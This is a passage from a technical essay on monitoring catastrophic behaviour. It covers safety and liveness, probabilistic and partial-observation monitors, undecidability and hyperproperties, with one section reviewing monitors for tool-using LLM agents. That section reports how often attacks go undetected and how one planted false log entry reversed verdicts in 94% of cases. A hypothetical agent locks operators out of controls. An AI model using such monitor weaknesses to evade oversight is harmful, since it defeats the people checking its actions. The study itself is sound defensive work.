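Between steps 10 and 60, the resident will die but can still be saved. A judge who knows what people will do can convict during those fifty steps, but a judge who knows only what they can do has to wait. This knowledge doesn't change the point of no return, which depends on the antidote. If a fire had destroyed the city's whole stock at step 5, and no more could arrive in time, the point of no return would have been step 10.

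A sound conviction at step 60 comes too late to save anyone. This is true whenever K includes everything people could do, because the judge convicts only when none of it would help. An alarm meant to prevent the death has to go off before the verdict is settled. It should report that a death will follow unless someone acts, which is a weaker claim than a conviction.

Announcing the conviction at step 10 could make it false. The judge may know that the operators will not hand out the antidote, but this may be true only because nobody has told them about the poison. If they learn of it from the conviction, they may open the medicine store. A judge whose verdicts reach the operators therefore has to include their possible reactions in K. If they might react in time, the judge has to wait at step 10 instead of convicting.

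### Lévy's zero-one law

A judge often cannot say that a continuation is impossible, only that it is unlikely. Let Pr be a probability model that covers both the agent's actions and the observations, so that it gives a probability to every finite history and, from these, to C. After n steps, the judge's probability of catastrophe is

pₙ = Pr(C | the first n steps).

**Theorem 5 (Lévy's zero-one law).** If histories follow the model, then with probability 1, pₙ tends to 1 when the history lies in C and to 0 when it lies in P.

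The judge's probability is a martingale, because a judge who expected it to be higher tomorrow should already have raised it today. It stays between 0 and 1, and a bounded martingale converges with probability 1. Its limit is the probability of C given the complete infinite history. That history determines whether the catastrophe occurs, so the limit is either 1 or 0. The lecture notes *Martingales in discrete time* use the same step to prove Kolmogorov's related law for independent random variables. The theorem requires C to be a set to which the model can assign a probability, as is every definition used here.

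A judge who guesses "catastrophe" whenever pₙ is above 1/2 converges to the truth with probability 1. By Theorem 4, no judge of "Permanent outage" converges to the truth on every history. These results are consistent because the histories on which this judge fails have total probability zero under the model. The adversary from the proof of Theorem 4 can still produce such a history. If a real adversary controls the valves, the model is wrong and the guarantee of convergence with probability 1 no longer applies.

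The theorem doesn't say how fast the probability converges, or that it ever reaches 1. Suppose an outage begins and the chance of a repair is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, because parts and skills disappear. Suppose also that a repaired supply never fails again. As in the earlier example with poisoned readings, the probability that no repair ever comes is 1/2. After n years without a repair, the probability that the outage is permanent is

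pₙ = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

This rises to 99% after 98 years and approaches 100% without reaching it. The supply can recover in any year, yet half of all such outages are permanent.

For "will never" to be true while "can never" is false, the chance of recovery has to fade toward zero. Vandenhove (2025), in the slides *Martingale Theory for the Average MDP Enjoyer*, states a theorem about random processes that move between states. For any goal and any probability p above zero, if the process is infinitely often in a state from which it has at least probability p of reaching the goal, then it reaches the goal with probability 1. This also follows from Lévy's law, because the probability of reaching the goal has to tend to 0 or 1, and it can't tend to 0 if it keeps returning to p or more. So if the city always has at least a 1% chance of eventually getting its water back, a permanent outage has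 probability zero.

### Convicting before certainty

A judge who accepts a small risk of error can use pₙ directly.

**Theorem 6.** Let e be a number between 0 and 1, and let the judge convict at the first step where pₙ is at least 1 − e. If the model is correct, a conviction is wrong with probability at most e, and with probability 1 the judge convicts on every catastrophic history.

For the first claim, we can group the convicted histories by the log the judge had read when convicting. Given any of these logs, the probability that the history lies in P is at most e, because the judge convicts only when this holds. Each convicted history is in exactly one group, so the overall probability of error is an average of numbers that are at most e. The second claim holds because, by Lévy's law, pₙ tends to 1 on a catastrophic history and so eventually passes 1 − e.

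For example, suppose the supply fails, and the engineers think it equally likely that the damage is permanent or repairable. If it is repairable, the chance of a repair is 10% each year, and a repaired supply stays up. A permanent outage always produces n years without a repair, while a repairable one does so with probability 0.9ⁿ. By Bayes' rule,

pₙ = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ) = 1/(1 + 0.9ⁿ).

| Years without a repair | Probability that the outage is permanent |
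|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 89% |
| 30 | 96% |
| 43 | 98.9% |
| 44 | 99.04% |
| 66 | 99.9% |

A judge who convicts at 99% certainty (e = 0.01) convicts in year 44. Among 10,000 cities in this position, the outage is permanent in about 5,000, and the judge convicts in all of them. Of the other 5,000, about 48 are still waiting for a repair that will eventually come, and the judge wrongly convicts in those too. So about 48 of 5,048 convictions are wrong, or slightly less than 1%. Each further tenfold reduction in e takes about 22 more years.

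No sound judge who knows only the log could ever convict in any of these cities. Over 44 years without water, the judge learns only that more years have passed. A geological survey could settle the question in a month. If the survey shows that the aquifer is ruined beyond recovery, the probability goes to 1 at once.

Theorem 6 bounds the share of convictions that are wrong, but not the share of harmless agents that are convicted, which a wrongly accused person might care about. If 99.5% of agents of some type end in catastrophe, a judge with e = 0.01 convicts every agent of that type before the first step. Only 0.5% of these convictions are wrong, but they include every harmless agent. Harmless agents are much better protected when catastrophes are rare. If the initial probability of catastrophe is p₀, the judge convicts with probability at most p₀/(1 − e), because at least a share 1 − e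 of convicted histories are catastrophic. With p₀ = 0.001 and e = 0.01, the judge convicts at most one history in 990, and at most 1% of those convictions are wrong.

### Almost all continuations

Kupferman and Vardi also study a judge who convicts only when the probability of meeting the requirement is exactly zero. They call a finite history that leaves this probability at zero a prob-bad-prefix. Their example is a requirement that a system eventually stop allocating memory. Suppose the system reaches a state in which it allocates memory after every request. The requirement would still hold if requests eventually stopped arriving, so the history up to that point is not an ordinary bad prefix. But if requests arrive at random, the probability that they stop forever is zero, so the history is a prob-bad-prefix.

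This small relaxation is enough for systems with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. Kupferman and Vardi prove that, for every requirement a Büchi automaton can express, the violating histories without such a prefix have total probability zero. They describe this behaviour of the requirements as "safety-like".

This is because, with probability 1, a random walk on a finite graph eventually enters a group of states that it can never leave, and then visits every state in the group infinitely often. For "Permanent outage", if the group contains a state in which the supply is up, the water keeps coming back forever with probability 1. Otherwise, the supply can never return once the system enters the group, so the judge can convict at that point.

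In such a system, "will never recover" and "can never recover" differ only on histories of total probability zero. If the operators have the same small chance of fitting the spare pump on every day of the outage, they eventually fit it with probability 1. Kupferman and Vardi cite earlier results that whether the probability of meeting such a requirement is zero depends only on which transitions are possible, so the judge needs to know which repairs can happen but not how likely they are.

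The two outage examples seem to behave differently, and each breaks one of the conditions. In the example where the chance of a repair falls from 1/4 to 1/9 and so on, that chance depends on how long the outage has lasted, which a graph with finitely many states and fixed probabilities can't represent. In the example with a 10% chance each year, two states are enough, one for permanent damage and one for repairable damage, but the log is the same in both until a repair comes. This breaks Kupferman and Vardi's assumption that different states have different labels, which means their judge can always identify the current state.

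They also consider a version in which the user supplies a threshold γ and gets back a shortest run after which the probability of meeting the requirement is below γ. This is nearly the rule of Theorem 6, with γ in the role of e. The user can also fix a maximum length and ask for the run that leaves the lowest probability. A longer run allows a more certain verdict, as with the years in the table.

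Kupferman and Vardi prove that deciding whether a temporal-logic formula has a prob-bad-prefix is exponentially easier than deciding whether it has an ordinary bad prefix. They also prove that the shortest prob-bad-prefixes are exponentially shorter than the shortest ordinary ones.

### When the model is wrong

All these verdicts depend on K or Pr, which people often disagree about in real disputes over catastrophes. The geologist convicts at step 300 because the city has no other source of water. If the city opens a desalination plant at step 90,000, the outage was not permanent and the conviction was false. The geologist reasoned correctly from K, but K did not contain the true history.

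This is a serious objection, and no definition of soundness can remove it. Relative convictions and acquittals are guaranteed to be true only if K contains the true history. For example, a judge who wrongly believes that a new filter can't fail might acquit the water agent under "Poisoning" on the day the operators install it. Such a false acquittal could do more harm than a false conviction.

Bollig notes that a model may include executions that are impossible in reality. Extra histories of this kind in K can only delay or prevent a verdict, whereas missing histories can make a verdict false. A cautious judge should therefore leave a history in K when in doubt. But a judge who leaves in every history has K = Ω and can never convict under "Permanent outage", so any verdict under that definition depends on assumptions about which histories are possible.

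Suppose one expert says that after any earthquake the supply will keep coming back forever, and another says that it will eventually go down for good. A judge who trusts the first expert acquits at the first earthquake, and a judge who trusts the second convicts. A judge who knows only that one of them is right must allow for every history that either expert considers possible. After an earthquake this judge can never reach a verdict, because every finite log with an earthquake fits both experts' claims. Henzinger and Saraç use a similar example to show that a requirement can be monitorable under each of two assumptions but not under their union. They prove that such a requirement stays monitorable under the union if no log that supports one verdict under one assumption can be extended to a log that supports the opposite verdict under the other.

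A judge can also test the model against the log. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) describes monitors that additionally check whether the run follows the assumptions. If no feasible history begins with the log, K is wrong and the judge should withdraw any verdict that relied on it. This check helps only when the error shows up early enough. The first reading from the desalination plant would expose the geologist's mistake, but it comes 89,700 steps after the conviction.

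Some assumptions can't fail this test. "The operators eventually mend every broken pump" is a liveness property, so no finite log can refute it. Henzinger and Saraç prove that for every requirement P there is a liveness assumption under which P becomes a safety property. Their construction removes exactly the catastrophic histories that have no bad prefix. For "Permanent outage" it removes every catastrophic history, so the judge has to assume that the supply always comes back. The requirement is then a safety property only because no feasible history violates it, and the judge will never raise an alarm. Before relying on a claim that a requirement is safe relative to what the judge knows, the council should check which catastrophes the assumptions exclude.

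Probabilities can be wrong too. In the example with the 10,000 cities, suppose the true chance of repairing a repairable outage is 5% a year instead of 10%. The judge still convicts in year 44, but 9.5% of the convictions are wrong instead of 1%. If the true chance is 1% a year, 39% of the convictions are wrong. Records of earlier outages in other cities would help correct the estimated repair rate, though they may contain few outages that lasted for decades.

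A judge who is unsure of the model can weight several models and average their predictions. If the true model has positive weight w, Lévy's law still holds under it, because any event with positive probability under the true model also has positive probability under the average. The guarantee against errors is weaker, though. Under the true model, the probability of a wrongful conviction is at most e/w, which is 10% when e = 0.01 and w = 0.1. To lower this bound to 1%, the judge would have to convict only when the averaged probability reaches 99.9%.

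Experience improves the weights. Cohen and Hutter prove that, if the true model is among the candidates, the predictions of the agent's top-weighted models come to agree with the truth with probability 1. But this agreement covers only predictions about the history that actually occurs. Two models might make the same predictions until seawater first enters the aquifer, after which one predicts that the aquifer is lost forever and the other that it recovers within ten years. While the aquifer is intact, every new reading fits both equally well, so the ratio of their weights never changes, as with Cohen and Hutter's true model and its pessimistic twin. At step 300, when the judge first needs to know which model is right, thirty years of readings from this waterworks would not help, and the judge would have to rely on what geologists have learned from other aquifers.

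## Events the judge cannot see or compute

So far, the log has recorded everything the definition mentions, and the judge could work out whatever followed from it. Real judges may lack either advantage. Suppose a buried pipe cracks at step 50 and sewage seeps into the water, but the judge's log contains only pressure readings. Under "Poisoning", the full history of the waterworks has a bad prefix at step 50, but the judge cannot convict because the log shows "pressure normal", as on every other day.

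### Inferring a fault from its effects

Bollig models partial observation with a function, obs, that removes from each step of a history whatever the judge cannot see. The steps themselves remain, so the judge always knows how many have passed. After n steps, the judge knows that a fault has occurred if every feasible history that looks the same so far contains a fault by step n.

A system is **diagnosable** if there is a number D such that the judge always learns of a fault within D steps. In symbols, for all feasible histories w and v and every step k,

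(w has a fault at step k and obs(v[k + D]) = obs(w[k + D])) ⇒ v has a fault by step k + D.

Bollig's lecture notes illustrate this with four small systems. Each can be pictured as a water main that may crack once, where the judge sees a pressure gauge but not the crack. In all four, the gauge on an intact main always reads "normal".

| System | What the gauge reads if the main cracks at step k | When the judge knows |
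|---|---|---|
| S₁ | "normal" up to step k + 1, then "low" for ever | At step k + 2 |
| S₂ | "normal" for ever | Never |
| S₃ | nothing at step k, "normal" at every other step | At step k |
| S₄ | "normal" for some finite time, then "low" for ever | Eventually, with no limit on the delay |

In S₁, the judge convicts on the first "low" reading, because an intact main never produces one. In S₂, a cracked main and an intact one produce the same log, so even the endless log would not reveal the crack. In S₃, the missing reading reveals the crack, but only because the judge counts steps. If the recording software dropped blank lines, S₃ would look exactly like S₂. In S₄, the pressure falls after every crack, but the fall may come ten steps later or ten million. Whatever D the council chooses, some crack stays hidden for longer than D, so S₄ is not diagnosable in the usual sense, although the judge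 eventually learns of every crack.

S₄ is possible only because its set of feasible histories excludes the one in which the pressure stays normal for ever after a crack, though the pressure may stay normal for any finite time. Bollig notes that in a system with finitely many states and no exclusions of this kind, eventual detection always happens within a fixed number of steps. This is because, in a system with n states, a cracked main and an intact one that looks the same can be in at most n² different pairs of states. If the two look alike for more than n² steps after the crack, some pair repeats, and both mains could go round the same loop for ever without the judge telling them apart.

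Searching for such pairs also gives a fast test. Bollig shows that one can check in polynomial time whether a finite-state system is diagnosable with a given delay. Checking for the worst case, a system in which the judge can never learn of any fault, is PSPACE-complete. Security engineers call such a system opaque and often want one to hide private events.

A judge of a diagnosable system can also confirm that no fault had occurred by an earlier step. After 100 normal readings in S₁, the judge knows that the main had not cracked by step 98. In S₄, the judge can never rule out a crack at step 1. Bollig proves that a single judge can learn of every fault within D steps if and only if, in every fault-free run, it can confirm that no fault had occurred as of D steps earlier.

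The equivalence fails when several judges each see part of the log. Suppose that one step after a fault, a lamp flashes once at either the north or the south pumping station, and each station has its own engineer. Whoever sees the flash knows that a fault occurred. But when there has been no fault, neither engineer can confirm this for any past step, because neither knows whether the other lamp has flashed. An engineer who watched both lamps could confirm that no fault had occurred up to the previous step.

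### How a safety property can become a liveness property

"The main never cracks" is a safety property over the full histories of all four systems, because any history in which the main has cracked is a bad prefix. To convict, however, the judge needs an observed log that only catastrophic histories could have produced. Such a log is a relative bad prefix, except that the judge must also allow for everything the log leaves out. Every crack in S₁, S₃ and S₄ eventually produces such a log, but no crack in S₂ does.

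In other systems, the endless log shows whether the requirement was violated, but no finite part of it does. Suppose a pump has a shaft that may snap, and the judge sees only whether the supply is up or down. The judge knows that the pump eventually stops for good if the shaft snaps, and that every outage ends if it doesn't. Over full histories, "the shaft never snaps" is a safety property. In terms of what the judge sees, a snapped shaft is equivalent to "Permanent outage", so the requirement becomes a liveness property and the judge can never convict. If the city fitted a sensor to the shaft, the requirement would again be a safety property for the judge, with no change to the definition.

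So the council has to choose its sensors along with its definition. Kannan, Kim and colleagues describe a monitoring system from the late 1990s that made this choice explicit in *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*. Users wrote the requirement in terms of abstract events and separately described how to extract each event from the running program. If a new requirement mentioned an event that nobody recorded, users found out before the program ran. Kannan and colleagues observe that most other approaches start from a given log, which leaves out the question of whether that log records the right events.

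### A program that may never stop

A judge may also see everything and still miss a bad prefix. A weak judge, for example, may not recognise a harmful act, which is partly why Christiano's oracle can be a team more competent than the agent. For some definitions, though, no judge is competent enough to recognise every bad prefix.

Suppose the water agent can type a program into the plant's computer, one character per step, and then start it. The log contains the full text of the program. While the program runs, it locks the operators out of the controls. The council adopts a definition called "Lockout", under which a history is catastrophic if the agent starts a program that, given unlimited memory, would never halt by itself.

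The requirement behind "Lockout" is a safety property. Nothing that happens at the waterworks after the agent starts a program x can change whether x would halt. If x would never halt, the log up to the start of x is a bad prefix. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide for every x whether x halts (the halting problem).

Giving the judge more time does not help either. Suppose a sound judge, itself a computer program, eventually convicted on every history in "Lockout". To find out whether x halts, we could run x while feeding the judge a log in which the agent types x, starts it and then waits for ever. Either we would see x halt, or the judge would eventually convict and we would know that x never halts. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A program can still convict in easy cases, such as an obvious endless loop, but every such judge misses some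 catastrophic histories.

Now suppose that each program's last instruction opens the sluice gates, so the danger comes from programs that finish. Under the second definition, "Flood", a history is catastrophic if the agent starts a program x that would halt. The bad prefix again ends when the agent starts x, and no program can tell for every prefix whether it is bad. But the judge can simulate x, one instruction per line of the log, and convict when the simulation halts. Every catastrophic history then leads to a conviction, though, as in S₄, the delay has no fixed limit. Nobody can compute a limit from the text of x either, since that would also solve the halting problem. If the plant's computer is as fast as the judge's, the gates will have opened by the time the judge convicts.

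"Lockout" is easier to judge if the judge can revise its guesses. If the agent can start only one program, the judge can guess "catastrophe" when the program starts and withdraw the guess if a simulation of the program halts. These guesses converge to the truth on every history, as in Putnam's trial-and-error procedures.

### What a computable judge can detect

A set of finite histories is decidable if a program can determine whether any given finite history belongs to it. The set is recursively enumerable if a program can list its members, perhaps without ever finishing.

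**Theorem 7.** Let P be a safety property. A computable sound judge can convict on every catastrophic history at the earliest possible step if and only if the set of bad prefixes is decidable. A computable sound judge can convict on every catastrophic history at some step if and only if the set of bad prefixes is recursively enumerable.

The claim about the earliest step follows directly, because such a judge convicts on exactly the bad prefixes. For the other claim, suppose a program lists the bad prefixes. After each step of the log, the judge runs the program a little further and convicts if the list so far contains a prefix of the log. Every bad prefix eventually appears on the list, so the judge convicts on every catastrophic history.

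Conversely, suppose a sound judge eventually convicts on every catastrophic history. To test whether h is a bad prefix, we check all its continuations of length 1, then length 2, and so on, until we reach a length at which the judge has convicted on every continuation. There are finitely many continuations of each length. If h is a bad prefix, the search ends, by the same tree argument that gave a fixed deadline for requirements with an empty boundary. If h is not a bad prefix, some continuation avoids the catastrophe, so the judge never convicts on it and the search never ends. Running this search on all finite histories in parallel lists the bad prefixes.

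Theorem 7 helps explain why two published versions of the limit differ. Kannan and colleagues state that a monitor can detect violations only if the violating prefixes form a decidable set. They add that the MaC framework can detect violations of every safety property that meets this condition, citing Viswanathan and Kim (2005), *Foundations for the Run-Time Monitoring of Reactive Systems*. Aceto and colleagues, summarising work by Kim and Viswanathan, require only that the set be recursively enumerable. A judge who must convict at once needs the set to be decidable, while recursive enumerability is enough for a judge who may convict late. "Flood" meets only the weaker condition, and "Lockout" meets neither.

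Undecidable safety properties are common. Roşu shows in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* that for any set of whole numbers, there is a safety property that is as hard to monitor as membership in the set is to decide. There are also as many safety properties as real numbers, but any specification language has only as many formulas as there are whole numbers, so most safety properties have no formula in that language. This need not worry a council, which can only adopt definitions it can write down, but "Lockout" is more worrying because it can be written in one sentence.

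### The cost of convicting at the first possible step

Even when a program can recognise every bad prefix, doing so may take a lot of memory and processor time. *Computational Analysis of Run-time Monitoring* (Kim, Kannan and colleagues, 2002) points out that a monitor shares both with the program it watches, so a heavy check can delay that program.

Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, study automata that read a finite log and accept it if it is a bad prefix. They call an automaton tight if it accepts all the bad prefixes and nothing else. If the requirement is a formula of linear temporal logic, the size of the tight automaton can be doubly exponential in the formula's length, n. When n is 5, 2ⁿ is 32, while 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about 4.3 billion. A judge doesn't have to store the whole automaton, because the algorithm described earlier, which tracks the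 set of possible states, needs only exponential memory.

Much of this complexity comes from requiring the judge to convict as early as possible. Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton fine if it accepts only bad prefixes, and at least one from every violating history. For the rule "the pressure is always normal", an automaton that accepts only at the step after the first abnormal reading is fine but not tight. Kupferman and Vardi construct a fine automaton for the kind of safety formulas people naturally write, and its size is only exponential in the length of the formula. A council that can tolerate a short delay should usually prefer a fine automaton to a tight one.

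The two kinds of automaton differ on rules with a hidden contradiction, such as "at every step, either the pressure is normal or valve 4 is both open and closed at the next step". The first abnormal reading completes a bad prefix, because no valve can be both open and closed. A judge who does not notice the contradiction can wait one more step, see where valve 4 is, and find the violation then. Kupferman and Vardi call the longer log an informative prefix, because it shows the whole violation without further reasoning.

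Some violations never produce an informative prefix. For example, no position of valve 4 after the first alarm will show that the two offices' rules about it cannot both be met, so a judge has to reason about the endless future to see the conflict. Kupferman and Vardi call such requirements pathologically safe, do not expect to meet them often in practice, and show that a program can detect them using polynomial memory. Such requirements may be more common when several offices write rules independently and nobody reads the rules together.

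*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a monitor with a similar trade-off. After every step, the monitor rewrites each rule into what the agent still has to satisfy, and it reports a violation when the remaining requirement simplifies to "false". Every violation it reports is real, but the report can come later than the first bad prefix.

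Rules about the past take much less computation to monitor. Roşu gives a monitor for rules of the form "always, some condition on the past holds", such as "no payment without an earlier approval", written in a standard temporal logic of the past. The monitor's work per step grows in proportion to the length of the rule, and its memory grows with the number of temporal operators.

### What the logs of language-model agents contain

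Agents built on language models often act by calling tools, such as functions that send emails or make payments, and published benchmarks include many logs of these calls. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) asked whether a formal monitor could enforce safety rules on such logs. They replayed logs from three benchmarks and ran no agents. AgentDojo has both harmless runs and runs under attack, STAC has only attacks, and R-Judge has records labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

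Five general rules each cover one kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, making payments, sending data out, and changing devices or settings. Each rule allows the action only after an approval. All five are safety properties that depend only on past events and take little computation to check.

| Logs | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (runs of the model GPT-4o) | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
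| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | (the collection has none) |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The logs rarely contained the information the rules refer to. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, in 6 of the 483 STAC runs and in 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. None of the three collections recorded real timestamps or the state of the system before and after each action. Computation was not the obstacle, since four monitors, including one whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 STAC runs.

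When a history contains no approvals, the rule "no payment before an approval" forbids every payment, and a keyword search would give the same verdicts. This is clearest in AgentDojo's banking tasks, because harmless jobs there also involve payments. The rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs.

Approvals are missing from AgentDojo because the user sends a single message and the agent then works alone, so nobody could have approved anything. The harmless runs did break the rule, and the monitor's verdict was correct but useless. In STAC, users send several messages, and a strict search of their text found permission in 39 runs, but it came before the harmful step in only 3. As a control, Kekatos and colleagues looked at τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail tasks in which the agent must get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 1,039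 of its 1,980 runs, the user gave permission before the change. Logs can therefore contain approvals, but only if the user can reply after the agent proposes an action.

The rules became more precise when the log contained more useful information. In AgentDojo's banking runs, the general payment rule flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 44.0% of harmless runs. A narrower rule, which flags a payment only if the payee has not appeared in earlier account data, flagged 70.0% of the attacks and 24.0% of the harmless runs. The harmless-run percentages are based on only 25 runs, but when Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the general rule flagged 75 runs that the narrower one did not.

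They could not use the recorded logs to test rules about approvals of a specific payment or about how recent an approval must be. For the timing rules, they wrote their own logs, which show that a monitor can apply such rules but not how often agents break them. They propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event, including the time, an identifier for the approval, and the state before and after.

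The narrower payment rule also assumes the log is truthful. When an attacker could plant a false entry in a form the monitor trusted, one entry was enough to reverse the verdict in 94% of 403 flagged banking runs. When the monitor accepted only answers to lookups the agent had actually made, none of the false entries tested succeeded, and the monitor flagged just as many attacks. The two versions gave the same results on untampered logs, so a test without false entries would not have shown which one was safe to use.

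Xiao and colleagues report much better results on two of the same benchmarks. When they replayed AgentDojo runs from 22 models, their rules reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. On R-Judge, the rules caught 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of the records they flagged were unsafe.

Xiao and colleagues' monitor had more information, so these figures do not show that it is better. For AgentDojo, they took the legitimate targets of each task partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a judge of a real agent would not have. For R-Judge, they derived the rules from the benchmark's list of risks, and their rules can also match patterns in the text of messages. Kekatos and colleagues concluded that most of R-Judge's unsafe records leave no trace in the structure of the log. The higher figure suggests that much of the harm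 can be detected in the text, at least by someone who knows which risks to look for.

For τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, Xiao and colleagues kept the 37 policy rules that a monitor can check from the names, arguments and order of tool calls. They had to drop the rules that need facts from the company's database, so an agent could follow all 37 and still break the policy. In AgentDojo, 82% of the attacks that their rules missed involved no harmful tool call, so a judge who read only the calls could not have caught them.

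## Catastrophes that no single history shows

Better sensors and fuller logs help when a definition of catastrophe depends on what happened. Some definitions also depend on what could have happened, or how likely it was. The council might adopt any of these three kinds of definition.

| Name | The catastrophe | Two worlds with the same history |
|---|---|---|
| Lost option | At some step, the supply could no longer recover. | The main pump breaks and the city stays dry forever. The only spare pump works in one world and has rusted solid in the other, but nobody ever tries it. |
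| Blame | The agent caused the water to be poisoned. | The agent opens valve 4, and poison reaches the mains. If the agent had waited, the water would have stayed clean in one world but not in the other. |
| Risk | The agent's policy had more than a one in a thousand chance of poisoning the water. | The water stays clean forever. The agent had a one in ten chance of opening a tainted reservoir in one world, and a one in a million chance in the other. |

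In each row, the two worlds have the same endless log, but the catastrophe occurs in only one of them. A catastrophe set C either contains a history or leaves it out, so no such set can represent these definitions. Their requirements are therefore not safety properties, liveness properties or mixtures of the two.

### Trees of possible histories

A judge who knows which histories are feasible can treat "can never recover" as an ordinary definition. But in the rusted pump example, the two worlds differ in which histories are feasible.

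Computer scientists describe such cases with branching time. They arrange all the histories that a world allows in a tree whose root is the empty log, and each log branches into the logs that could come next. The actual history is one path through this tree. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example that it should always be possible to turn off a phone, even if its owner never does. Linear temporal logic can't express this because its formulas describe one path at a time, but branching-time logics can, using operators for "on every path" and "on some path". The requirement behind "Lost option" is that from every point in the tree, some path leads to a step where the supply is up.

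Manolios and Trefler (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, treat a requirement as a set of trees whose paths are all endless. There are two ways to take a prefix of such a tree. A finite-depth prefix cuts every path by some fixed step. A non-total prefix cuts at least one path but may leave others endless. In both cases, one can extend the prefix only where a path was cut. This gives four classes:

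- **Universally safe:** every violating tree has a finite-depth prefix that no extension can rescue.
- **Existentially safe:** every violating tree has a non-total prefix that no extension can rescue.
- **Universally live:** every finite-depth tree has an extension that meets the requirement.
- **Existentially live:** every non-total tree has an extension that meets the requirement.

For example, "no path ever shows poison" is universally safe. "Some path returns control" is existentially live, because a path that was cut off can always be extended until it returns control. "Every path returns control" is universally live but not existentially live, because a non-total prefix may already contain an endless path that never returns control. Manolios and Trefler (2001) explain in *Safety and Liveness in Branching Time* that the names come from the two path operators.

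The requirement behind "Lost option" is universally live. Even a complete map of everything that could happen in the first 1,000 steps would not prove that recovery is impossible, because the water might return on some path at step 1,001. But if the judge could see the whole endless future of one point in the tree, and every path in it was dry, nothing added elsewhere in the tree could satisfy the requirement. So the requirement is also existentially safe, if we set aside worlds with only one possible history. For single histories, only the trivial requirement Ω is both safe and live. The "Lost option" requirement can be both because the two labels here refer to different kinds of prefix. To show that an option is gone, one needs to know about an entire future, as the geologist did with the ruined aquifer.

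Manolios and Trefler prove that every requirement on trees is the intersection of a safe part and a live part. They show that both parts can be universal, both can be existential, or the safe part can be existential and the live part universal. A decomposition into a universally safe part and an existentially live part can fail to exist. For example, the only universally safe set that contains "every path returns control" is the set of all trees, so the live part would have to be the requirement itself, which is not existentially live.

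Even a universally safe requirement can be impossible to monitor. Suppose the first reading shows whether inspectors are present, and the council requires the agent to take the same next action either way. A tree two steps deep is enough to show a violation, but the judge sees only one of its branches. Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011) give a similar example, in which a system must react differently to two inputs, and point out that a monitor can't follow two branches at once.

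They also identify requirements for which one branch is enough, which they call reactive safety properties. Their example is a coffee machine with two rules. After someone presses the coffee button, the machine must either report a failure at once or eventually brew. After someone presses the emergency button, it must never brew again. Suppose a customer asks for coffee and the machine's next output is neither coffee nor a failure message. The customer may still get coffee, so this history has no bad prefix. But someone could press the emergency button first, and the machine would then break the first rule. The machine therefore has at least one possible history that violates the rules, and a judge can convict the machine without being able to convict the history. (Ehlers and Finkbeiner conclude that the machine must answer every request with a failure message, though brewing at once would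 also obey both rules.)

### Comparing the history with one that didn't happen

One simple test for blame is whether the water would have stayed clean if the agent had done nothing but wait. A well-known problem is that this test clears an agent that opened valve 4 if a contractor would have opened it a minute later. The council might also prefer to compare the agent with a competent human operator. But any test of this kind compares the history that happened with at least one that didn't.

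Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced the term "hyperproperties" for requirements that involve several histories. They represent a system by the set of all histories it can produce. A hyperproperty is a set of these sets, which represent the acceptable systems. An ordinary requirement P corresponds to the hyperproperty that contains every subset of P. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, lists information flow, knowledge and robustness among the concepts that require comparing several histories.

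Clarkson and Schneider's main examples come from computer security. One is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. To check it, one deletes the high-clearance users' commands from a history and asks whether the system could still have produced the same observations. This check is very close to a test for blame. If we replace the commands with the agent's actions and the observations with the water readings, noninterference means that the agent has no effect on the water.

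To extend safety to hyperproperties, Clarkson and Schneider replace the bad prefix with a finite set of finite histories. Let M be such a set, and write M ≤ T if every history in M is a prefix of some history in T. A hyperproperty **H** is **hypersafety** if

(∀T ∉ **H**)(∃M ≤ T)(∀T′) ( M ≤ T′ ⇒ T′ ∉ **H** ).

Suppose an observer watches a system and may reset it at any time to start a new run. After a finite time, the observer has a finite collection of partial runs. If the requirement is hypersafety, every unacceptable system can produce such a collection that proves it unacceptable, whatever else the system can do. A hyperproperty is **hyperliveness** if every finite collection of partial runs can be extended to an acceptable system. Every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety property and a hyperliveness property, as in Theorem 1.

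Suppose that the readings at the waterworks depend only on the agent's actions and on outside conditions that the log records, such as rainfall. The council requires that opening valve 4 never makes the difference between clean and poisoned water. Two finite logs can then prove a violation if they have the same outside conditions and the same actions, except that the agent opens valve 4 in one and waits in the other, and only the first shows poison by step 50. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement k-safety if k histories are always enough to show a violation, so this one is 2-safety. Some hypersafety properties have no such limit. For example, a system that splits secrets into shares might be required never to reveal all the shares of any secret. Showing a violation can take k runs for a secret with k shares, and k can be any number.

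Comparing two logs depends on the waterworks being deterministic. If chance plays a part, poison might also appear in some runs where the agent waits, so a single run where it waits and no poison appears proves little. Clarkson and Schneider find the same division in security. Noninterference is hypersafety for deterministic machines, but a standard version for nondeterministic systems, which requires certain further histories to be possible, is hyperliveness, because any finite collection of runs can be made to satisfy it by adding the missing histories.

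Blame is also hard to establish when the harm itself is. Suppose the agent cuts a cable and never returns control, but would have returned it if it had left the cable alone. Showing that the cut made the difference requires both endless histories, because after any finite time the agent that cut the cable might still return control. Clarkson and Schneider give a security example with the same structure, in which one run of a program ends, the other never does, and no finite part of the pair shows the violation.

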